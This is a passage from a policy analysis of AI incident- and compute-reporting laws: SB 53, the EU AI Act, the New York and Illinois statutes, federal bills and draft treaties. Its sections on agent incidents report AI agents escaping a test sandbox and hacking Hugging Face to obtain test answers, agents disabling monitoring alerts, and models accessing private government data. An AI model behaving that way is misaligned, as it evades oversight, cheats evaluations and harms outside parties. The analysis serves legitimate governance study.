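Executive Order 14110 covered more of the training process than any of the state laws. It told the Commerce Department to require companies developing, or intending to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but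 had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power, regardless of any model. A cluster of that size has about 100,000 H100 chips, at the peak speed given in the Commission's guidelines. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days.

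Several bills in Congress would restore federal reporting. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on June 25, 2026, is the most direct. Developers would have seven days from discovery to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Commerce would pass the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Under the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), Commerce would decide which models the duty applies to after consulting developers and other experts on the reporting thresholds.

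The bill has not become law. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9477* (2026), a tracking page from June, shows it with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and lists no hearings or amendments.

The Great American AI Act, a broader proposal, began as a discussion draft on June 4. Developers would report accidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and pay $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. CAISI would license the auditors, who would report to it, according to a bill summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, whereas an Illinois auditor reports to its client. The licensed auditors would judge whether a company's safety framework was adequate and whether the company had followed it.

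The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the draft's sponsors turned one part of it into the FRONTIER Act, which keeps the independent audits and transparency reports. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed that bill as still in committee in September. A third bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models and would also require incident reports, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

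Some of these proposals could leave authorities with less information than they have now. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a de facto national standard, since developers will operate nationwide. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft act could override all three. If Congress passed such an override before 2028, the first Illinois audit might never happen.

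### The duties side by side

| Law | Trigger | What the developer owes | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Model meets, or will meet, the condition for high-impact capabilities | Notice with supporting information | 2 weeks | Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Report and corrective measures | Without undue delay; first report in 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | As above |
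| California SB 53 | Release; critical safety incident; internal use | Transparency report; incident report; risk summary (large developers) | By release; 15 days or 24 hours; every 3 months | Public; Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California, plus operating in the state | As in California, plus disclosure statement (large developers) | Incidents: 72 or 24 hours; statement: before operating | Public; office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only; $1,000 a day over the statement |
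| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027 and 2028) | As in New York | As in New York, plus annual audit (large developers) | Incidents: 72 or 24 hours; audit report public within 30 days | Public; emergency management agency; attorney general | As in New York |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (House bill) | Dangerous capability, breach or incident in a model that Commerce designates | Report | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce | Not in force |
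| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Planning or training a model above 10^26; holding a large cluster | Plans, security measures, test results; cluster location and power | Ongoing; quarterly under the proposed rule | Federal government | The order set no fine |

The penalties differ far more than the deadlines do. A company with $20 billion in revenue might go a year without publishing a required framework and transparency report or sending four required quarterly summaries. If a court counted six violations and imposed the maximum for each, the company would owe $6 million in California. In New York, it could owe $16 million if the court treated the last five as subsequent violations, plus $365,000 for the missing disclosure statement. The European maximum for a company of that size is about $600 million.

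A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it does not face these fines in any of the three states because the penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers. This exemption may matter for companies crossing the compute threshold for the first time, since a well-funded start-up can easily spend more on a training run than it earns in a year.

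### When a developer denies being covered

Take the developer whose training logs add up to 1.3 × 10^26 operations while it claims 9 × 10^25. In California it owes everything SB 53 requires of a frontier developer. It files nothing, as a company with a real 9 × 10^25 model would, and the state sees no difference between the two. The developer does not even have to tell the state a lie, because no form asks for the number. (SB 53's ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risk and its management, and binds only frontier developers.)

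The denial does not change the company's legal position. If the attorney general can prove the true compute count, every missing document is a violation. But the developer decides for itself whether these duties apply, and if it decides they do not, the authority has no record of that decision. A state attorney general can investigate a suspected violation but first needs a reason to suspect one, and SB 53 gives no agency a specific power to demand a compute count from a company that has not come forward.

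Illinois's audits have the same limit, since only a company that accepts that the law covers it will hire an auditor. An auditor could still catch a company that admits to one frontier model but hides another, if the records revealed the second model.

European law reaches further, because Article 53 also requires providers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold to keep technical documentation, including the computing resources used in training, and give it to the AI Office on request. The Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. A provider that claims 8 × 10^24 FLOP must therefore be able to produce a record for that figure, and knowingly answering a request with a false record is evasion that the Commission can fine. Openly released models below the threshold are exempt from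 the documentation duty, but the Commission can still use Article 91 to request information it needs to assess compliance.

Article 52 also lets the Commission designate a model without the provider's cooperation when it learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has notified. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include compute, the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of business and other users in the EU. Outsiders can observe some of these, so the Commission could designate a popular and capable model while its provider was still disputing the compute count. The provider can request reassessment no sooner than six months after designation, and only with new reasons.

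Designation can apply to a model below the threshold, so it covers companies that avoid the threshold as well as those that lie. It works less well against a model that nobody outside the company knows about. According to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, an analysis by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the Act covers only models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before that. The Commission's broad view of what counts as placing on the market narrows this exclusion but does not remove it. A company that used a secret model purely for research could argue that it had no duties under the Act.

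California's law covers that company, at least on paper. Its definition of a frontier developer, which New York shares, depends on training and includes compute that a company only *intends* to use. This should prevent a company from arguing in the middle of a run that it has not yet crossed the threshold. The definition may also cover a company that planned to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations but stopped at 9 × 10^25 because it was worried about the law, since it started the run with the necessary intention. The company would reply that it never made a frontier model, because the statute defines one as a model that *was trained* with more than 10^26 operations. That argument has some merit for the incident duty, which concerns incidents with frontier models. An accident in the third week of a run, at 3 × 10^25 operations, might not be reportable even though the developer is already a frontier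 developer.

Illinois left out the words about intention, and its definition covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, where California's says "has trained". Under the Illinois wording, a company could argue that it stopped being a frontier developer when its training run ended. A court may well reject this argument, because the duties that apply at release would make little sense if they ended before release, but California's wording avoids the question.

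The New York and Illinois laws are better worded than SB 53 to cover the two affiliates that split one model's training. Both define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", a phrase missing from SB 53's definitions. Two affiliates that planned the 8 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 stages together could therefore count as one frontier developer in those states. The phrase would not cover an affiliate that decided on the second stage independently.

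A model close to the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is about ten times over the European threshold of 10^25. If the developer sells it in Europe, it must notify the Commission and provide supporting figures, and the Commission must publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models. A Californian official can infer from the list that a model is probably above 10^25 FLOP, but not whether it is above 10^26. The Act's confidentiality rules also limit what the Commission may share with foreign regulators. Even so, a developer misleading California would have to either give the Commission the true figure or lie to it too and risk Europe's much larger fine.

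Other people can also prompt an inquiry. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so a competitor or an employee can notice which developers are missing. All three states must accept incident reports from the public. Their agencies must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's reports is optional. California and Illinois protect certain employees who report violations.

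New York and Illinois could close part of the gap without new legislation. Their agencies can ask for more in the disclosure statement, so either could add a line for training compute. New York's office may also consider additional reporting requirements if they serve safety and transparency. The state could later check the reported compute against records, but only companies that file the form would report it. To get a figure from a company that says it is below the threshold, the state would have to ask every developer above a much lower threshold, as Europe does, or base the duty on something easier to observe than a training run, as the revoked executive order did with large clusters.

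## The reporting laws in their first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the public does not yet know how many incident reports it has produced. California's Office of Emergency Services will start publishing annual reports in 2027, with the incidents combined and the names removed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The public cannot get the individual incident reports through records requests, because the Legislature exempted them from the state's Public Records Act, along with the internal-use summaries and employees' reports.

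Developers may report more frankly if their reports are confidential. But outsiders who know about an event cannot check whether the developer reported it, and the combined figures will not show this either. A low number of reports in 2027 could mean that little went wrong or that developers did not report events. The legal definition is also narrow enough to keep the number low even if developers report everything it covers.

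### An allegation about safeguards

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project publicly alleged that OpenAI had broken it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the company's first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk on its internal scale. OpenAI's published safety framework requires special safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the release would be a violation if the group is right.

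OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was accompanied by long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the model's safety report. It believed the model lacked such autonomy but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment.

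The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The objection about timing has some force, since nobody can object beforehand to a clarification published with the model. But the timing does not establish bad faith. OpenAI may have always understood its framework that way, or it may have adopted the reading to justify the release. Only its internal messages from before February could show which is true.

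The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published the framework and the safety report, so anyone could compare them. A developer that wrongly claims to be below the compute threshold does not publish either document.

### The agent incidents as reporting cases

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reached the same conclusion.

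Most of the definition clearly did not apply. Loss of control counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and nobody reported either. The damage was far below $1 billion. The one clause that might apply covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI said that the attack showed agents could "work around technical controls" and "collaborate through unapproved channels", in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That comes close to what the clause describes. However, an agent can get around a control without deceiving anyone, and the clause also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk.

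LawAI, a legal research institute, is less certain than the state and considers it "far from clear" whether the breach was reportable under SB 53 or under the New York and Illinois laws, neither of which was in force yet. When independent lawyers and the office that receives the reports disagree about such a prominent case, a developer that decides not to file can plausibly claim good faith.

OpenAI disclosed its role fairly quickly once it knew. According to its August technical report, the attack took place on July 11–13, and the company discovered on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI (2026) announced its part on July 21, one day after the discovery and eight days after the attack ended. That would have been well within even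 the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois.

A shorter deadline would therefore not have produced the news sooner. The delay came from OpenAI's failure to notice, and each state deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported earlier signs. Under the reasonable-belief tests in New York and Illinois, such signs could start the deadline, but only if they point to an event that the definition covers.

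OpenAI had no legal duty to report when it made its announcement, but Hugging Face had already gone public and was investigating, so the announcement is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if no one else knew. The Australian case is a little more informative. OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, including data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI learned of the Medicare access in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

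That delay was at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. If SB 53's 15-day deadline had applied, OpenAI would have met it only if it discovered the access on or after August 26. The deadline probably did not apply, because no one was injured. SB 53 also does not require a developer to tell a foreign government or any other victim.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned | When it disclosed | Reportable under SB 53? |
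|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21, publicly | No, according to the state; LawAI finds it unclear |
| OpenAI models access Australian Medicare data | June | August | September 10, to the Australian government | Probably not, without an injury |
| OpenAI's internal agents disable monitoring | Not public | Not public | Early October | Possibly, under the deception clause |

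The third case fits the statute best. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An agent that switches off an alarm to hide its actions from staff is arguably deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. OpenAI could reply that catastrophic risk did not materially increase. Any report it filed with the state would be confidential, so the public would not know about it. The October disclosure is better evidence of candour than the one about Hugging Face, because no outside victim was likely to reveal the problem.

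Other companies had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private lawsuit filed in November, lists more, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to paywalled Georgia vote-count data. It says several companies were by then investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. The number comes from opponents who want a court to stop the companies, and it mixes attacks with lesser events. Even if only a small part of it is accurate, most of what goes wrong at frontier developers never has to be reported to the state as an incident.

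### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

State officials used older powers to seek information they had not received under SB 53. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and also served a subpoena, in September according to the Los Angeles Times and in October according to IBTimes UK. He sued on November 16.

The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law on public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while it knowingly used a flawed testing environment and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

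OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of the full set of cases. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and published detailed technical and independent reports. In a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), it added that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

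No court has ruled on any of this, and the complaint is one side's account. If it is roughly right, the company disclosed the number of incidents but not the details the state needs to judge them, which shows that a general duty to answer questions achieves little when a company answers narrowly. An authority asking for a compute count could face the same problem, because a developer might hand over the total but withhold the chip logs needed to check it.

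The case also shows that the older laws give the state limited financial leverage. Bonta seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000. The count could be much higher, since the state also alleges misleading statements to the public. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its testing and surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, and those orders are more likely to matter to a company of its size.

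### Europe's first months

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026, so there is much less experience to judge. A binding request for the records behind a compute figure would be the most direct test of honest counting, but outsiders would learn little from it unless they also knew whether the records matched the figure.

The Commission's list of systemic-risk models will be more useful to competitors and researchers, because they can look for missing models. If a widely used model is absent, either it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP or its provider has not notified the Commission, and they could ask which. California has no such list.

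The Hugging Face attack might also have been easier to report in Europe, because the voluntary Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt. But it is unclear which models the duty covers. CBS News reported that the test involved two models, one of which OpenAI had not released, while KQED cites a Bloomberg report that there were three. OpenAI could argue that the Act does not cover an experimental model that never reached the European market.

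### How California responded

In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It had opposed the stricter SB 1047 two years earlier (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said it was a mistake that SB 53 did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

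Governor Newsom signed an executive order on September 18. It told state agencies to convene experts and recommend changes to the law within two months. Random Lengths News lists four changes for them to consider:

- adding loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack to the definition of a critical safety incident
- placing an independent verification organisation inside each frontier company, to carry out regular audits and evaluations
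- having companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified to standards that such an organisation finds adequate
- requiring a "kill switch" that can shut a frontier model down, with continuing checks that it works

The order also sped up two laws that Newsom signed earlier in the year. SB 813 sets up a framework for the independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law requires a company to hire anyone, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). For now, then, they help only companies that want to prove their honesty.

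The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations on November 18. The advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and the design of legal systems at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. According to Random Lengths News, the recommendations would make the state, rather than the companies, responsible for setting baseline safety standards. Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and would have to report more kinds of incidents. The state could cap the use of AI to design more capable AI and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown. Most of these proposals would need new legislation, and Newsom had raised the possibility of a special session.

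The wider incident definition would fix the problem that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Under it, OpenAI's 80 losses of control could have led to up to 80 reports, each with a deadline, instead of a disputed answer to a subpoena months later.

The published headline proposals would do much less about a developer that denies being covered, because none would require companies to report a compute count. Testing during training could help indirectly, since an evaluator working inside a company might notice a run much larger than the company admits. But this depends on which companies have to let evaluators in. The September order referred to frontier companies, so a developer claiming 9 × 10^25 operations could keep evaluators out. The November summary refers to standards for "all AI companies". If the legislature took that literally, a false compute count would no longer exempt a developer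 from the basic rules, but those rules would also burden thousands of small firms that the thresholds were meant to spare.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, was the lead writer of *Trust but Verify*, the guide to implementing SB 53, which came out eight days before the recommendations. The guide lists which companies the law covers, how detailed safety frameworks are, and how officials sort incident reports among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. Singer and his co-authors expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious, and they want California to make sure the government gets enough information about them.

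Sorting reports will become harder if the state adopts the wider definition. If every large developer reported every loss of control, the office could have hundreds of reports to read, and a developer acting in bad faith could bury a serious event among trivial ones. The office has gained some expertise, since Michael Chen, one of the guide's writers, now works there. Another of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has moved to Anthropic.

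They argue that the law is worth having because it generates evidence about AI risks, which legislators can use before they commit to stricter rules. The first year only partly supports this. Under SB 53, OpenAI had published a commitment that the Midas Project could hold it to. But the facts about the Hugging Face attack came from the victim, from OpenAI and from outside investigators, and the state had to go to court to seek the rest.

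### No confirmed evasion of a threshold

No developer has been publicly confirmed to have evaded an AI compute threshold. The Midas Project's allegation concerned safeguards, and the disputes over the agent incidents concern testing, monitoring and disclosure. OpenAI did not base its defence against the Midas Project on a claim that SB 53 didn't apply to it.

This is weak evidence that evasion has not happened, because the public would not see evasion that was successfully concealed. The evidence is weaker when discovery is less likely. Suppose someone in January 2026 saw a 20 per cent chance that a developer would evade a threshold during the year. If an evading developer had a one in ten chance of being found out by the year's end, a year without a discovery should lower that estimate only to about 18 per cent. If the chance of discovery were four in five, the estimate should fall to about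 5 per cent.

The lower chance seems more accurate for the American laws. Hugging Face noticed the attack because someone had broken into its servers, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. When a company understates its compute total, there is no victim whose logs would reveal it. No state requests the total on its forms, and the attorney general's office may decline to confirm that it is investigating a company, as it did in February. An employee could report the understatement, but that report would also be confidential.

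The companies in the news also have less to gain from this kind of evasion. OpenAI, Anthropic and their largest rivals are known to build frontier models and would find it hard to claim otherwise. A developer approaching 10^26 operations for the first time would gain more from a false count, and fewer journalists and watchdogs would be reading what it publishes. The record of 2026 contains almost nothing about such developers.

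## Proposals to report advances that thresholds do not count

Better algorithms can bring a capable model below a fixed threshold even when the developer counts compute honestly. Suppose a start-up plans a model that would need just over 10^26 operations, then finds a way to get the same ability from a seventh of the compute. The finished model takes about 1.4 × 10^25 operations and falls outside the American laws. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that one past advance, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), cut the compute needed for a given ability 7.2-fold, or about two years of ordinary progress at once.

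An authority could respond to such advances by lowering the compute threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the vetoed SB 1047 all made a public body responsible for revising their thresholds. But that body has to know how fast the compute needed to train a dangerous model is falling, and the estimates that *The Closing Window* (2026) collects range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Developers know more than outsiders because they see their own unpublished results, so a law could require them to report the advances themselves, however much compute a model used. Some proposals would require developers to report what a model can do, and others how they trained it.

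### Reporting what a model can do

In June 2024 a group of researchers proposed a scheme for the coordinated disclosure of dual-use AI capabilities. These capabilities pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon, though some also have defensive uses. The scheme is based on a practice in cybersecurity, where someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately so that others can fix it before it becomes public.

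Anyone who tests models could be a "finder", whether the developer, an evaluator it hires, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder reports to the developer and to a coordinator, ideally a US government office that Congress would choose. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to "defenders", who may be government agencies, AI companies or others such as DNA synthesis firms. In one of the scheme's examples, a developer discovers partway through a training run that its model can attack critical infrastructure on its own. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, and the agency checks the finding.

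The definition of a dual-use capability does not depend on compute, so a report could concern a model of any size. The government could also order tests of other models that had been enhanced in similar ways after training. If a technique that uses little compute had made one small model dangerous, officials could look for the same effect in others. However, the scheme would start with the most advanced models and cover more models later.

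Its designers interviewed 66 experts, many of whom independently called the existing definitions of dangerous capabilities too vague. Vague definitions may lead companies to report everything for fear of being held liable for silence, which would overwhelm the coordinator, or to withhold reports that they fear the law won't protect. The designers want Congress to provide legal clarity for people reporting from outside government and a standards body to work out common terms with developers.

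A developer acting in bad faith can more easily avoid reporting an advance by not looking for it. The scheme assumes good tests, but Scholefield and colleagues describe testing as an immature science in which changing the prompt can significantly alter the result. A company that runs a few weak tests may truthfully say it found nothing. Outside finders reduce this problem for released models, which they can test themselves, but they can do little about models that a company keeps for internal use.

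### A definition without a duty

A 2023 draft treaty for a global compute cap comes closer to naming such advances directly. It would ban AI systems above 10^24 operations and regulate those above 10^21. It defines an "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in algorithms, methods, architectures or techniques that either reduces the computing, data, time or cost needed to develop advanced AI or improves what AI can do.

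No later article uses the term. The reporting article covers evidence of dangerous AI development, insights about dangerous capabilities, suspected breaches of the treaty and other threats to global security. States would report these to each other, and civilian developers would have to share the same information through a separate channel. The start-up with the sevenfold saving would have to report it only if it counted as a potential threat to global security, and the draft does not specify who decides that.

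The drafters expected algorithmic progress and new prompting techniques to reduce the compute that a dangerous system needs, so they wanted states to meet at least once a year to review the upper threshold. Adding algorithmic improvements to the reporting article would give states information for that review. But the definition sets no minimum size for an improvement, so an engineer who cut the compute needed for training by 1 per cent would have to report it, and a large company might file hundreds of reports a year.

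### Approved methods and restricted research

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have a more drastic aim, which is to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold, and monitor those above 10^22.

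Before a monitored run starts, the host state must declare it to the agreement's technical body and supply all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and they must approve the run in writing. Any method not on the list is forbidden until the technical body adds it, so a developer never has to decide whether its new method is an advance. This guards against bad faith better than a duty to volunteer discoveries does, because the inspectors read the code themselves.

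However, developers may train models with fewer than 10^22 operations without approval, and nobody reviews the code for those runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10^22 operations in about a week. A sevenfold reduction in compute would bring a model that used to need 7 × 10^22 operations down to that limit.

For that reason the agreement also restricts research on training improvements that would significantly raise general capabilities or dramatically cut the compute required, on methods designed to evade the thresholds, and on better AI chips. The technical body sorts this research into "controlled" work, which states must monitor and open to review, and "prohibited" work, which they must stop. States must also set up secure systems for reporting and containing prohibited discoveries made by accident.

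Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But they argue that because both compute and algorithms make AI more capable, limiting only one lets progress continue through the other. If better algorithms kept reducing the compute needed by about threefold a year, consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough for dangerous AI, and governments would have to monitor those computers or give up on limiting AI progress. Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring morally undesirable even if it worked.

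### Informants, interviews and inspections

Code review covers only declared runs, so the draft protects anyone who in good faith gives a member state or the agreement's bodies credible information about a violation, including secret research and false declarations. States may not punish informants or their relatives, confidentiality agreements do not bar them from reporting, and member states must offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues also considered paying informants, but noted that governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their own countries.

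A member state can also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections a year in any one state's territory.

The approval rule weakens this power. The Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China. As the draft stands, either country could veto an inspection on its own soil, where inspections matter most. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's intelligence services as a second check, but those services could at best raise a suspicion, and the other country could then refuse to let anyone confirm it.

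Inspections are also better at finding chips than new training methods. A hidden data centre has a location and a power supply, but a new training method may exist in a few files and in the heads of the people who wrote them, so an authority has to ask those people to find it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could check a company's declarations with its employees. The company would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspecting side controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that nobody could pick out an informant. The employees would read the parts of the declarations that concern their own work and say whether these match what they know. An engineer could therefore expose a plot without knowing about it. For example, if a company declared 9 × 10^25 operations but left out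 a stage the engineer had worked on, the engineer could reveal the omission just by reporting the mismatch.

Both sides would agree beforehand on what the interviewers may ask, and employees could not hand over models, data or code outside a secure system. If interviewers pressed for more, the employees could tell their employer. Baker and colleagues also suggest paying informants, but only when someone can confirm the allegation independently, because rewards might tempt people to make up allegations.

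They count the number of staff involved as an advantage. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. But they call the method's effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. With 287 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94 per cent. With five people, it is about 5 per cent. Real chances are not independent, and a company would pick its five most loyal people, so the 5 per cent figure may be too high.

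A large training run needs the larger group. A new method may need only the smaller group until the company uses it, so hidden research is harder to catch than a false compute count. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even the larger group may shrink as AI systems take over engineering work.

### What counts as an advance

A workable duty needs a minimum size for the advances it covers, such as a halving of the compute needed for a given ability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the compute a method saves can depend on the size of the model, which complicates such tests. The gains from replacing an older network design with the transformer, and from a later change in how developers balance model size against data, were much larger at high compute than at low compute.

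A university group could find a method that cuts the cost of its small models by 10 per cent and, in good faith, not report it, although the same method might halve the cost of a frontier model. A frontier company acting in bad faith could test its discovery only on small models and report that the saving fell below the minimum for reporting. A rule would have to state the scale at which to measure the saving, and few organisations other than the largest developers could afford to measure it.

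If the largest savings appear only at high compute, the companies with the most chips are best placed to discover them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) also points out that researchers need compute to develop and validate new methods. A reporting duty could therefore apply only to the companies with the most chips, which would spare universities. The trigger could be a company's total compute, which is close to the company-based trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour.

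Reports would also need to cover more than training efficiency. The same paper also counts better use of hardware and longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) as innovations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds new ways of using inference compute, which training thresholds do not count. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted excludes prompting methods from its definition of frontier methods. Its technical body would instead periodically test existing models to see whether new ways of using them had made them more capable.

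In that agreement the technical body sets the boundaries, subject to an American or Chinese veto, and answers researchers' questions about them. In an emergency, its director can change the boundaries immediately for up to 30 days. Speed matters because a developer can use a better algorithm in its very next training run, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out. An annual review like California's could come after several such runs.

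### Whether reports would spread the method

The most serious objection to reporting methods is that the reports could be stolen or leaked. A report that describes a sevenfold saving in training compute may show a competent reader how to build a model with fewer chips. The objection applies much less to reporting capabilities, because a report that a model can attack power grids does not explain how to build that model.

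The 2024 disclosure scheme deals with the milder version by informing defenders early and privately, and the public later. Its designers admit that this helps only while hostile actors either do not know about the capability or cannot access a model that has it.

Scher and colleagues rely on secure facilities to protect methods. Inspectors read code and data on site, the system logs their access, and they may not carry storage devices away. But the draft agreement also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If an American researcher accidentally discovered a forbidden method and reported it as the agreement requires, the Chinese government would receive the report. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information but consider racing towards superintelligence the greater risk. Their argument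 depends on both governments keeping to the ban after learning the method.

The limits that Baker and colleagues place on interviews protect large files better than ideas, because an employee cannot recite a model's weights but might explain an efficient training method in a few sentences.

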